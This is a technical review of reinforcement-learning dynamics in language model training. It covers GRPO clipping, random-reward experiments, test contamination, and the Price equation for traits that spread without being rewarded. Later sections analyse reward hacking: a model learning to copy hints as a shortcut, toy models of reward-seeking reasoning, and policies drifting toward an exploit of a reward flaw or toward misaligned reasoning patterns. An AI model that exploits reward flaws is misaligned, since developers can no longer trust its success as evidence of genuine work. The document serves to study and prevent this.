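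Random rewards offer a way to study clipping separately from the reward. Suppose the training program ignores what the model wrote and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by flipping a fair coin. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, and the coin treats all answers alike, so each answer's advantage $A$ is zero on average. The advantage is also independent of the text. Without clipping, a token's contribution to the gradient is $A$ times the gradient of its ratio $\rho$, and the average contribution is

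$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho]=0$$

This step requires the ratio to be independent of the answer's coin flip, which holds if the program uses each answer in only one update. If it goes through the same answers twice, the first pass moves each ratio in the direction of its answer's coin flip, so the two are no longer independent.

Even when the updates average to zero, each one reinforces some answers and discourages others. The policy therefore changes at random, and a run can end up better or worse by chance.

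With clipping, the positive and negative advantages no longer cancel outside the range. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, derive what is left over:

$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}\left[c(\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\rho\right],\qquad c(\rho)=\begin{cases}+1 & \rho<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & 1-\epsilon\le\rho\le 1+\epsilon\\ -1 & \rho>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average advantage when negative advantages count as zero, about 0.48 in groups of 16. Below the range, clipping leaves only the positive advantages, which raise the token's probability, and above the range it leaves only the negative ones, which lower it.

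The table shows this calculation for four tokens whose probabilities have changed since the policy generated the batch. Advantages of 1 and −1 are equally likely, and the table gives each push as a multiple of the gradient of the token's log probability.

| Old probability | Current probability | Average push without clipping | Average push with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0 | −0.65 |
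| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.39 |

The remainder always pushes a token back toward its old probability, but unevenly. The push is nearly twice as strong on a rare token that has risen as on one that has fallen by the same amount, and a very common token is only pushed up. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping favors whatever the policy already does often. A common token should seldom lose a fifth of its probability within one batch, so most of this effect probably comes from holding rare tokens down.

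### Clipping and entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, the lower clipping limit makes entropy higher after an update than it would be after the same update without clipping. The upper limit makes it lower.

Clipping affects entropy mainly when one token has nearly all the probability. Suppose the leading token has 95% and many rare tokens share the other 5%. If updates on other answers lower the leading token to 93%, the rare tokens share 7%. Their ratios then average 1.4, so the upper clip blocks further increases for most of them. If the leading token rises to 97%, the rare tokens' ratios average 0.6, and the lower clip blocks further decreases. The leading token's own ratio stays between 0.97 and 1.03, so clipping doesn't affect it. The upper clip therefore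 lowers entropy by limiting the growth of rare tokens, and the lower clip raises it by limiting their losses.

Language models often meet this condition. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school problems, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. In a network with untrained weights, where all tokens are about equally likely, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

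With both limits at 20%, the upper clip had the larger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The upper clip may have had more effect partly because the gradient of a ratio equals the ratio times the gradient of the log probability, so the pushes it removes have weights above 1.2, while those the lower clip removes have weights below 0.8.

Park and colleagues also tested the two clips on a real network trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary GRPO update, copied the model and the optimizer's state, and ran the second update with neither clip, only one, or both. The lower clip alone raised average token entropy by 0.0005, and the upper clip alone lowered it by 0.0016. Each clip moved entropy in the same direction when the other was active. These changes come from a single update, but they show that the predicted directions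 can hold when tokens share weights.

When rewards depend on correctness, training lowers entropy even without clipping, because it suppresses wrong lines of reasoning. The two clips still affect entropy in the predicted directions. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each setting and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | Average accuracy of one answer | At least one of 32 correct |
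|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower clip | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper clip | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper clip left single-answer accuracy almost unchanged but helped the model solve more problems within 32 attempts. More than half of that gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In 15 runs of a smaller model with different pairs of clipping limits, higher entropy correlated with better results over 32 attempts but had no clear relation to single-answer accuracy.

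### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

DAPO raises the upper limit but not the lower one. This loosens the constraint on rare tokens and changes nothing for a token that starts at a probability of 0.9. With an upper limit of 28%, a token that starts at 0.01 keeps its upward gradient until it reaches 0.0128. If it rose exactly to its limit in every batch, it would take 13 batches to reach 0.1 with a 20% limit and 10 with a 28% limit. According to Park and colleagues, DAPO found that the wider limit reduced entropy collapse.

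GSPO uses a single ratio for each answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token answer doubles in probability and the others stay the same, this mean rises by only 0.07%. The rare token therefore keeps its gradient unless the answer as a whole has moved too far, in which case every token in the answer can lose its gradient at once. Because the mean moves much less than a single token's ratio, GSPO needs far narrower limits than 20%.

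CISPO, another GRPO variant, caps the ratio that weights each token's gradient but never removes the gradient. Suppose the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.01 to 0.015. GRPO with a 20% limit no longer pushes it up, while CISPO with the same limit still does, with a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5.

CISPO applies the same limit to positive and negative advantages, so under random rewards their contributions still cancel and the expected gradient is zero. GSPO keeps GRPO's rule, in which the limit depends on the advantage's sign, so the expected gradient can be nonzero. Training the same model on random rewards with GRPO and with CISPO would directly test whether this nonzero gradient matters.

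### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues started the dispute over random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, without a KL penalty, and changed only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
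| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Only the coin flip carries no information about the answer. A model rewarded for a common wrong answer may still learn from mostly sound reasoning, and one rewarded for boxing its answer learns to follow instructions. Randomly rewarding only one in a thousand answers also produced a large gain. Llama and OLMo models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell under random rewards.

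Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with rewards set by coin flips raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. On this account, clipping amplified the model's most common approach, which was also its most accurate. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code 98% of the time but was less accurate when it did, so amplifying code reasoning would not have improved its results.

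Changing the prompt or the start of the answer produced much of the improvement without any training. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Putting meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem raised it to 68.8%, almost as high as training with coin-flip rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers including this one, argue that researchers should claim improved reasoning only if the trained model at least beats the untrained model with a good prompt.

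Shao and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by comparing runs with and without clipping. Their standard setup generated 1,024 answers at a time and split them into eight updates, and clipping could affect all but the first. They removed clipping in some runs by deleting it from the code, and in others by making only one update per batch. Across several random seeds, runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it did not improve on average.

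This comparison is not conclusive. The single-update runs made only an eighth as many updates, so their models had less opportunity to change. The runs without the clip made the full number, but their results varied widely, and some reached high accuracy.

The experiment shows that a large gain on MATH-500 can occur without an informative reward. When Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, they kept the clipping explanation in the abstract and added that gains from random rewards may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

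### Contaminated test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argued that Qwen's gains came mainly from recalling test questions it had seen in pretraining. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it, then repeated the test with problems from LiveMathBench, a more recent collection.

| Model and test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the correct answer |
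|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 1% |

A model can't work out the exact wording of the missing part of a question by reasoning, so this is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in dialogue markers, lowered the untrained model's score. Without that format, the untrained model did about as well as the model trained on random rewards. Much of the apparent gain from random rewards therefore only made up for the drop caused by the chat format.

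They then generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers and operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance on both 5-step and 10-step problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar contrast on competition problems. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data cutoff, their rewards other than correctness changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 percentage points.

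The arithmetic results show that random rewards don't improve this model at every kind of mathematics. They don't isolate contamination as the cause, because the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in kind and difficulty. The accuracy reward was also more detailed than the coin-flip reward, since it gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

Contamination and clipping are also compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues themselves use Shao and colleagues' formula to argue that clipping favors memorized answers because the starting model already gives them high probability. If they are right, clipping amplifies answers that are correct because the model memorized them from contaminated data.

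*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the memorized answers inside the network. It reports that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall, and it identifies particular layers involved in the switch. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked. This assumes part of the conclusion, because the model could also have started using a better method.

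### Whether clipping supplies the signal

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. As in Park and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case.

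These runs show that the gains can occur without clipping. They are also evidence against lower entropy as the explanation, because accuracy improved while entropy rose.

Chen and colleagues also claim that clipping is too weak to provide a useful signal. They calculate that, with their settings, the typical size of the unclipped term is at least 17 times that of the correction from the upper clip. But under random rewards the unclipped term averages to zero, while the correction may not. The total effect of a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates, while that of independent noise grows with the square root of that number. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore match it after about 290 updates, within a 300-step run. The calculation shows that clipping matters little in any one update, but not how much its effects accumulate.

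Chen and colleagues also used random rewards to train a Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as the gradients exploded. With clipping, its accuracy also improved and did not collapse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker and possibly contaminated model, did not show similar gains. These results rule out an explanation that applies only to Qwen, and they suggest that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. Memorization may still have played a role, because the researchers found signs of contamination in the models from which the Llama model was derived.

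Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to models that are already accurate. Suppose a model gets 8 of 16 answers right. With proper rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group mean is 0.5, so each correct answer scores 0.5 above the mean and the 8 together score 4. Random rewards reduce this total to 0 on average, a loss of 4. If 14 of the 16 are right, the total with proper rewards is 1.75, so the average loss is only 1.75. The loss also varies less from group to group for the more accurate model.

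But in both cases, the average loss cancels the whole signal. Random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, no matter how accurate the model is. The calculation can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

### The same random rewards on different checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the starting model more directly. They used two published checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens during mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text.

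Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to newly written arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same rewards for both. The table summarizes 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

| Source of the answers | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
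|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners, so it can't explain this difference. Because the problems were new, the model is also unlikely to have been recalling specific answers, though it may well have seen similar problems before.

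The average gains are a better measure of what random rewards do than the best final accuracies, and they are much smaller. Coin flips carry no information about correctness, but a researcher who picks the best of 16 runs by testing them on held-out problems is using the correct answers.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and trained a later checkpoint 32 times under each of two conditions. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a math problem, the best run raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can therefore improve without training on any valid problems, provided that something in the prompt brings out its mathematical behavior. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned only a more reliable way to write out answers.

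### The algorithm, the starting model and chance

The evidence is strongest for the starting model. Mao and colleagues held the answers and rewards fixed and still found different average gains. The prompts also matter, because they determine which of the model's habits training can reinforce. Mao and colleagues cite a study by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical, but brought little gain on MATH when they came from general conversations.

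Much of the result of any one run depends on chance. When Mao and colleagues let the mid-training checkpoint generate its own answers, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. A paper that reported one run on one checkpoint could therefore have found either a large gain or a loss.

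The algorithm's effect on entropy is well established, because theory predicts its direction and controlled experiments confirm it. Its effect on accuracy is unsettled, because two teams using the same model and similar settings disagree about whether clipping helps. Park and colleagues' results suggest why entropy can fall without accuracy rising. Random rewards lowered entropy in every model family they tested, but making a policy more predictable improves its accuracy only if its most common behavior is good.

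The choice of reward can still matter a great deal. In Mao and colleagues' main experiment, rewards for correct answers raised the accuracy of the checkpoint from the end of pretraining by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.

### Stale answers and mismatched software

How often clipping takes effect depends on the number of updates per batch as well as the chosen limit. Mao and colleagues point out that with one update per batch, clipping never takes effect as long as the program computes the old and new probabilities in the same way.

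To save time, some systems generate answers with an older copy of the policy while training continues, which moves the ratios away from 1. The gap between the policy that generated the answers and the one in training is called off-policy drift. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.01 when the old copy sampled it, and updates on other answers have since raised it to 0.013. Its ratio is 1.3 the first time the program trains on the answer, so a positive advantage has no effect on it. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.007, a negative advantage has no effect. The more updates there are between sampling and training, the more tokens start outside the clipping range.

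A similar gap can arise even when the weights are identical. Developers often generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training program gives it 0.0125, the ratio is 1.25 before any training. The same difference of 0.0025 would barely change the ratio for a token with a probability of 0.9, so this problem also mainly affects rare tokens.

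A program can avoid this kind of clipping by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software, which sets the ratios back to 1. But the answers still come from a slightly different distribution, and the ratios no longer correct for it. Small errors also compound over a long answer. If every token's probability is 0.1% too high, the probability of a 1,000-token answer is too high by a factor of about 2.7.

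Two developers can therefore use the same reward and the same 20% limit but clip very different numbers of tokens. This might partly explain why Shao and colleagues' results conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, though neither experiment tests it. Recording the shares of tokens clipped at the upper and lower limits separately would make runs like theirs easier to compare.

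## How traits the reward never mentions can spread

Training a language model on a reward for correct answers can also make it more polite or more likely to agree with the user, even though the reward measures neither trait. If polite answers are correct more often than rude ones, reinforcing correct answers also reinforces politeness. The same thing happens in animal breeding. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations spotted coats and floppy ears also appeared. Evolutionary biologists have an equation for such side effects, and it applies exactly to a language model in training.

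### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 as a way to track a trait's average across generations under natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for training. Let $s$ be an answer's trait score, such as 1 if the answer contains code and 0 if it does not. The trait level $T$ is the average score over prompts and over the policy's answers to them. An update multiplies each answer's probability by some factor $\omega$, the new probability divided by the old one. To get the new trait level, weight each answer's score by its multiplier and average under the old policy. The new probabilities add up to 1, so the multipliers average 1, and the change is

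$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

A trait therefore becomes more common if answers with it get larger multipliers than answers without it. If no answer has the trait, or every answer does, the covariance is zero and the trait level cannot change.

The multipliers average 1 on each prompt separately, so the overall covariance is the average of the covariances within prompts. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt contains a greeting and no answer to a hard prompt does. Greetings then correlate with high reward across the whole data set. But the answers to any one prompt either all contain a greeting or all lack one, so training does not make greetings more common on those prompts. An auditor who correlated traits with reward across the data set would wrongly expect greetings to become more common.

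Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy formula is this equation applied to a whole training run instead of one update. The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty gives each answer its starting probability times $e^{R/\beta}/Z$. Using that factor as the multiplier in the equation gives their formula.

The derivation assumes that an update doesn't change an answer's trait score. This holds for any trait measured from the text, since an answer that contains code still contains it after the update. The assumption can fail for traits measured from a network's internal activity, because the updated network may process the same text differently. The change in the average score then has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, where $\Delta s$ is the change in the score of a fixed answer. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the second term the transmission term.

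### Where the algorithm enters

The reward affects the trait only through the equation's multiplier, which also depends on the baseline, normalization, clipping, any KL penalty and the parameter optimizer. So two algorithms that assign different multipliers to the same answers can change a trait by different amounts or in opposite directions.

The three-answer policy from earlier is a simple example. It writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and only C is wrong. If B is the only answer with a table, tables are associated with above-average reward. A natural-gradient step of 0.1 multiplies the probabilities of A and B by about 1.02 and that of C by 0.92, so tables become more common by 0.4 percentage points. An ordinary-gradient step of the same size multiplies A by 1.007, B by 0.999 and C by 0.979. Tables become slightly less common even though B is correct, because A's score rises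 three times as fast as B's.

In a real network, an answer's multiplier also depends on the other answers used in training. In their proof about strategy collapse, Huang and colleagues write the change in an answer's probability as a sum over every answer in the batch, including answers to other prompts. Each answer in the batch contributes its advantage times a measure of how strongly training on it affects the answer whose probability is being calculated. An answer can therefore gain probability even if the program never sampled it.

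### An illustration in which the trait changes direction

The next, hypothetical example assumes that each answer's multiplier is 1 plus a small constant, here 0.1, times its advantage. This assumption ignores effects between answers and is closer to the natural gradient than to the ordinary gradient.

Half the prompts are of medium difficulty, with a 50% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% success rate. The trait is using code. On medium prompts, 60% of correct answers use code and 30% of wrong ones do, a gap of 0.3. On hard prompts, 5% of correct answers use it and 95% of wrong ones do, a gap of −0.9.

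On a prompt with success rate $p$, the covariance between a right-or-wrong reward and the trait is $p(1-p)$ times the gap in the trait's frequency between right and wrong answers. This covariance is 0.075 for the medium prompts and −0.043 for the hard ones. With mean-subtracted advantages, the total is positive, so code becomes more common. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in very large groups, changes the two numbers to 0.150 and −0.196, and the total becomes negative. With the same rewards, one update raises the share of answers with code from 67.75% to 67.9% without the division and lowers it to 67.5% with the division.

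| Advantages | Medium prompts | Hard prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | 0.075 | −0.043 | 0.032 |
| Also divided by standard deviation, very large groups | 0.150 | −0.196 | −0.046 |
| Also divided, groups of 32 | 0.148 | −0.169 | −0.021 |
| Also divided, groups of 16 | 0.145 | −0.140 | 0.005 |
| Also divided, groups of 8 | 0.139 | −0.106 | 0.033 |

The reversal happens here only with fairly large groups, because small groups often contain no correct answer to a hard prompt and so produce no update. With groups of eight, code becomes more common under both rules. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which would be large enough.

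The rules push a trait in opposite directions only if the two gaps also have opposite signs and the right relative size. With these success rates and very large groups, the gap on hard prompts must be between 2.3 and 5.3 times the gap on medium ones. In groups of eight, the range narrows to between 3.9 and 5.3 times. Many traits will fall outside this range, and for them the choice of rule affects only how fast they change.

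The two runs may not keep moving in opposite directions. If the gaps stay the same while the model improves on the hard prompts, mean-subtracted advantages also start to make code less common once the success rate on those prompts passes about 9%. Code would then be declining in both runs, though from different levels.

### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking when a trait that the reward does not explicitly target spreads or declines because training moves probability between answers. They first studied it in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, all equally likely at the start. Every answer had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also had a trait, and they controlled how strongly it correlated with quality. They trained the policy with GRPO for 2,000 updates, using groups of eight answers.

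The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. Average reward followed the same course in every condition, so it could not show whether the trait was spreading or declining. The Price equation reproduced the changes in the trait's frequency, but this was guaranteed because the equation is an identity and the researchers could compute every probability in the toy policy.

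For a language model, researchers have to estimate both sides of the equation. Soubki and colleagues sample answers from one saved version of the model and compute each answer's probability under that version and the next. The multiplier is the second probability divided by the first, and its covariance with the trait score predicts the change in the trait. They then compare this prediction with the trait level in newly sampled answers.

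Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. In five conditions, each prompt included a hint, for example that another person had suggested D. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. The reward was always 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Every condition used the same underlying questions and had three runs of 100 updates.

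To measure how much the model followed hints, the researchers gave it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They calculated how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

When training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, changing the hint had almost no effect on the model's answers. The final Price estimates, averaged over the three runs, differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033.

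The threshold makes sense for a model that cannot do the arithmetic. The model was told to give only an option letter and could use at most 16 tokens, so it had little room to work out the answer. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the reward. Copying hints therefore earned reward directly, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. The experiment shows a model learning a shortcut that increased its reward but was not part of the reward's definition. It is weaker evidence about traits that merely accompany success.

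The researchers varied the hints but used the same algorithm in all 18 runs. It divided advantages by the group's standard deviation and used no clipping, KL penalty or division by length. The results show that the training prompts can determine whether a trait spreads, but not how much the algorithm contributes.

The same setup could measure this at a hint accuracy that the experiment did not include. Suppose the hints are right 30% of the time, and the model cannot do the arithmetic and chooses evenly among the other options when it doesn't copy the hint. Mean-subtracted advantages would push it toward copying every hint, because copying is still right more often than guessing. Under the arcsine objective that GRPO follows in very large groups, the best policy copies only about 45% of hints. The more the model copies, the less often it succeeds on prompts with wrong hints, and GRPO's division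 by the standard deviation gives those prompts extra weight. In the experiment's groups of eight, this extra weight is too small and both rules lead to full copying, so a test would need larger groups.

### Features inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into many features, each active on only some text. Before training Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems, they chose 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features: the five most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five almost uncorrelated. They treated each feature as a trait and scored an answer by the feature's highest activation on any of the answer's tokens.

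They measured the features at layer 12 and at first trained only the layers after it. The score of a fixed answer therefore could not change, so any change in the features had to come from selection. Over 20 GRPO updates, the positively correlated features generally became stronger and the negatively correlated ones weaker. Most of this change happened within about five updates, while the share of correct training answers kept rising, from 16% near the start to 63% near the end. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

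The initial correlations are an indirect guide to selection. The researchers calculated them across answers to many different questions, but selection acts only on differences between answers to the same question. A feature that is active on easy questions would correlate with correctness even if it were equally strong in right and wrong answers to each question.

Training all the layers instead made transmission important for some features. It averaged 55% of the size of the total change among positively correlated features and 2% among negatively correlated ones. In the first three updates, training favored answers in which one feature was strong, which raised that feature's level by about 0.10. But the network's response to a given text also changed, which lowered the level by about 0.15. Someone who saw only the overall drop would wrongly conclude that training had selected against the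 feature.

The multipliers were hard to estimate over these first three updates. A few answers had multipliers so large that the 512 samples carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted answers. The researchers therefore measured both terms again with new samples and no multipliers, and found the same opposing signs in all three runs.

Soubki and colleagues suggest that developers track unwanted traits throughout training and subtract a penalty from the reward if one starts to spread. Such penalties call for caution, because the length penalties that Lamparth and colleagues tested suppressed one trait but made the model more overconfident. The suggestion also leaves out the option of changing the algorithm and keeping the reward, which could help if the trait spreads because of the multipliers that the algorithm assigns.

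### From accounting to prediction

The Price equation explains a change only after it has happened, because calculating the multipliers requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore call it an accounting mechanism. Forecasting a change requires an extra assumption about how the multipliers will evolve.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes such an assumption, using ideas from population genetics. If a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the sampled answers, and those answers have a mean normalized advantage $\bar A$, then each batch adds

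$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

to the behavior's log-weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant for the training recipe. A behavior found in 1% of answers thus gains a tenth as much per batch as one found in 10% with the same advantage. This is the ordinary softmax gradient again, in which rare answers start slowly.

The model's developers agree with earlier industry reports that a model's behavior after supervised fine-tuning predicts its behavior after reinforcement learning. But they found that a behavior's frequency could change dramatically. Combining the initial frequency with the advantage gave better predictions. They compared predicted reward gains with actual ones across 318 post-training runs.

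The constant and the advantage in the formula both depend on the algorithm. The constant covers everything in the recipe that sets the overall speed. The advantage is measured in units of the group's standard deviation, so its size depends on how much the other answers' rewards vary. Suppose a behavior adds 0.02 to the reward. If rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, the behavior adds 0.4 to the advantage. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it adds 0.04 and spreads a tenth as fast. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would add 0.02 in both cases.

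In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They report testing it empirically across training pipelines and models. The researchers hope measurements will provide a common way to compare and test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. Their practical goal is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can act on the cause.

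### A toy model of reward-seeking

One trait of particular concern is reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on the conclusion. Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, which leaves open whether those computations will include thoughts about the reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* tries to explain when they will.

In the post's model, the policy answers either by reasoning about reward or by using a local skill, meaning a way of doing the particular task without that reasoning. Each kind of answer has its own success rate, which improves with practice at a speed the post calls its learnability. Both kinds can eventually reach perfect success, so neither has a permanent advantage.

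With a single task, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may succeed more often at the start and spread before the local skill catches up, or it may start out equally successful but improve much faster. If the local skill improves quickly enough, the policy learns to earn full reward without reasoning about reward.

Training on many tasks can change the result, because learning on one task transfers to others. If practice on each of 50 other tasks strengthens reward-seeking on a given task by a tenth as much as practice on the task itself, reward-seeking grows six times as fast as it would with one task. A local skill that does not transfer grows no faster. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, provided that it starts with a higher success rate than the local skills and transfers at least as well. Greater variety can also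 make up for a lower starting frequency. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. Simulations in which tasks differed in difficulty and similarity gave qualitatively the same result.

The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help the policy do it while thinking about reward. A reader also objects that the model includes no penalty for learning a skill. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the local skill for each task, learning it as well may add too little benefit to outweigh such a penalty. The same reader notes that reward-seeking is not the only widely useful skill, since arithmetic also helps on many tasks.

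The model has no term for the training algorithm, but the earlier calculations suggest where one would go. If thinking about the grader helps mainly on hard tasks, dividing by the standard deviation would give such thinking a larger share of the total push than subtracting the mean alone would. The author leaves out penalties on long reasoning, which would discourage reward-seeking if it takes extra tokens. GRPO's division by length could have a similar effect, because it reinforces shorter correct answers more strongly than longer ones. No experiment has yet tested either possibility.

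### The starting policy and the route to hacking

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, published toy models that focus on the starting policy. The models use a softmax policy with three options, like the three-answer policy above. In one version, the options are to attempt a task faithfully, to exploit a flaw in the reward, or to fail. Faithful attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and so earn 0.8 on average. The exploit always works and earns 1.

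In this model, following the exact gradient leads the policy to the exploit if faithful attempts and the exploit are equally likely at the start. If the exploit starts out rare, the policy first learns to attempt tasks faithfully and moves to the exploit only after much more training, so a good starting policy delays hacking but doesn't prevent it.

The length of the delay depends on the algorithm. Under the ordinary gradient, a policy that starts with 20% faithful attempts and otherwise fails needs about 20 units of time to reach 95% faithful attempts. In the second stage, a policy that makes faithful attempts 99% of the time and uses the exploit 1% of the time needs about 270 units to reach an even split. Under the natural gradient, the two stages take about 5 and 23 units. The second stage is therefore about 14 times as long as the first under the ordinary gradient, but only about 4 times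 as long under the natural one. As a result, a developer who stops training when performance levels off is more likely to stop before the exploit spreads if training follows the ordinary gradient.

Sampling makes the outcome less certain. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and a high learning rate, some runs reached the exploit from starting points where a run following the exact gradient would still have been at the faithful solution. An early batch that happened to contain the exploit was enough to cause this. Runs from a single starting point also ended further apart than with larger batches and a lower learning rate. A developer can make such accidents less likely by using larger batches and a lower learning rate, without changing the reward.

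In Geodesic's last model, the options are patterns of reasoning. An aligned pattern and a misaligned one succeed equally often during training, but the misaligned one leads to different behavior outside it. Because both earn the same reward, the pattern that is more common at the start becomes dominant. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical success rates throughout training but behave differently on new tasks.

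These two patterns are mathematically equivalent to the equally rewarded answers A and B, so the ordinary gradient widens the lead of whichever pattern starts ahead, while the natural gradient preserves the starting ratio. The ordinary gradient is therefore the better choice if the desired pattern starts ahead and the worse choice if it starts behind.

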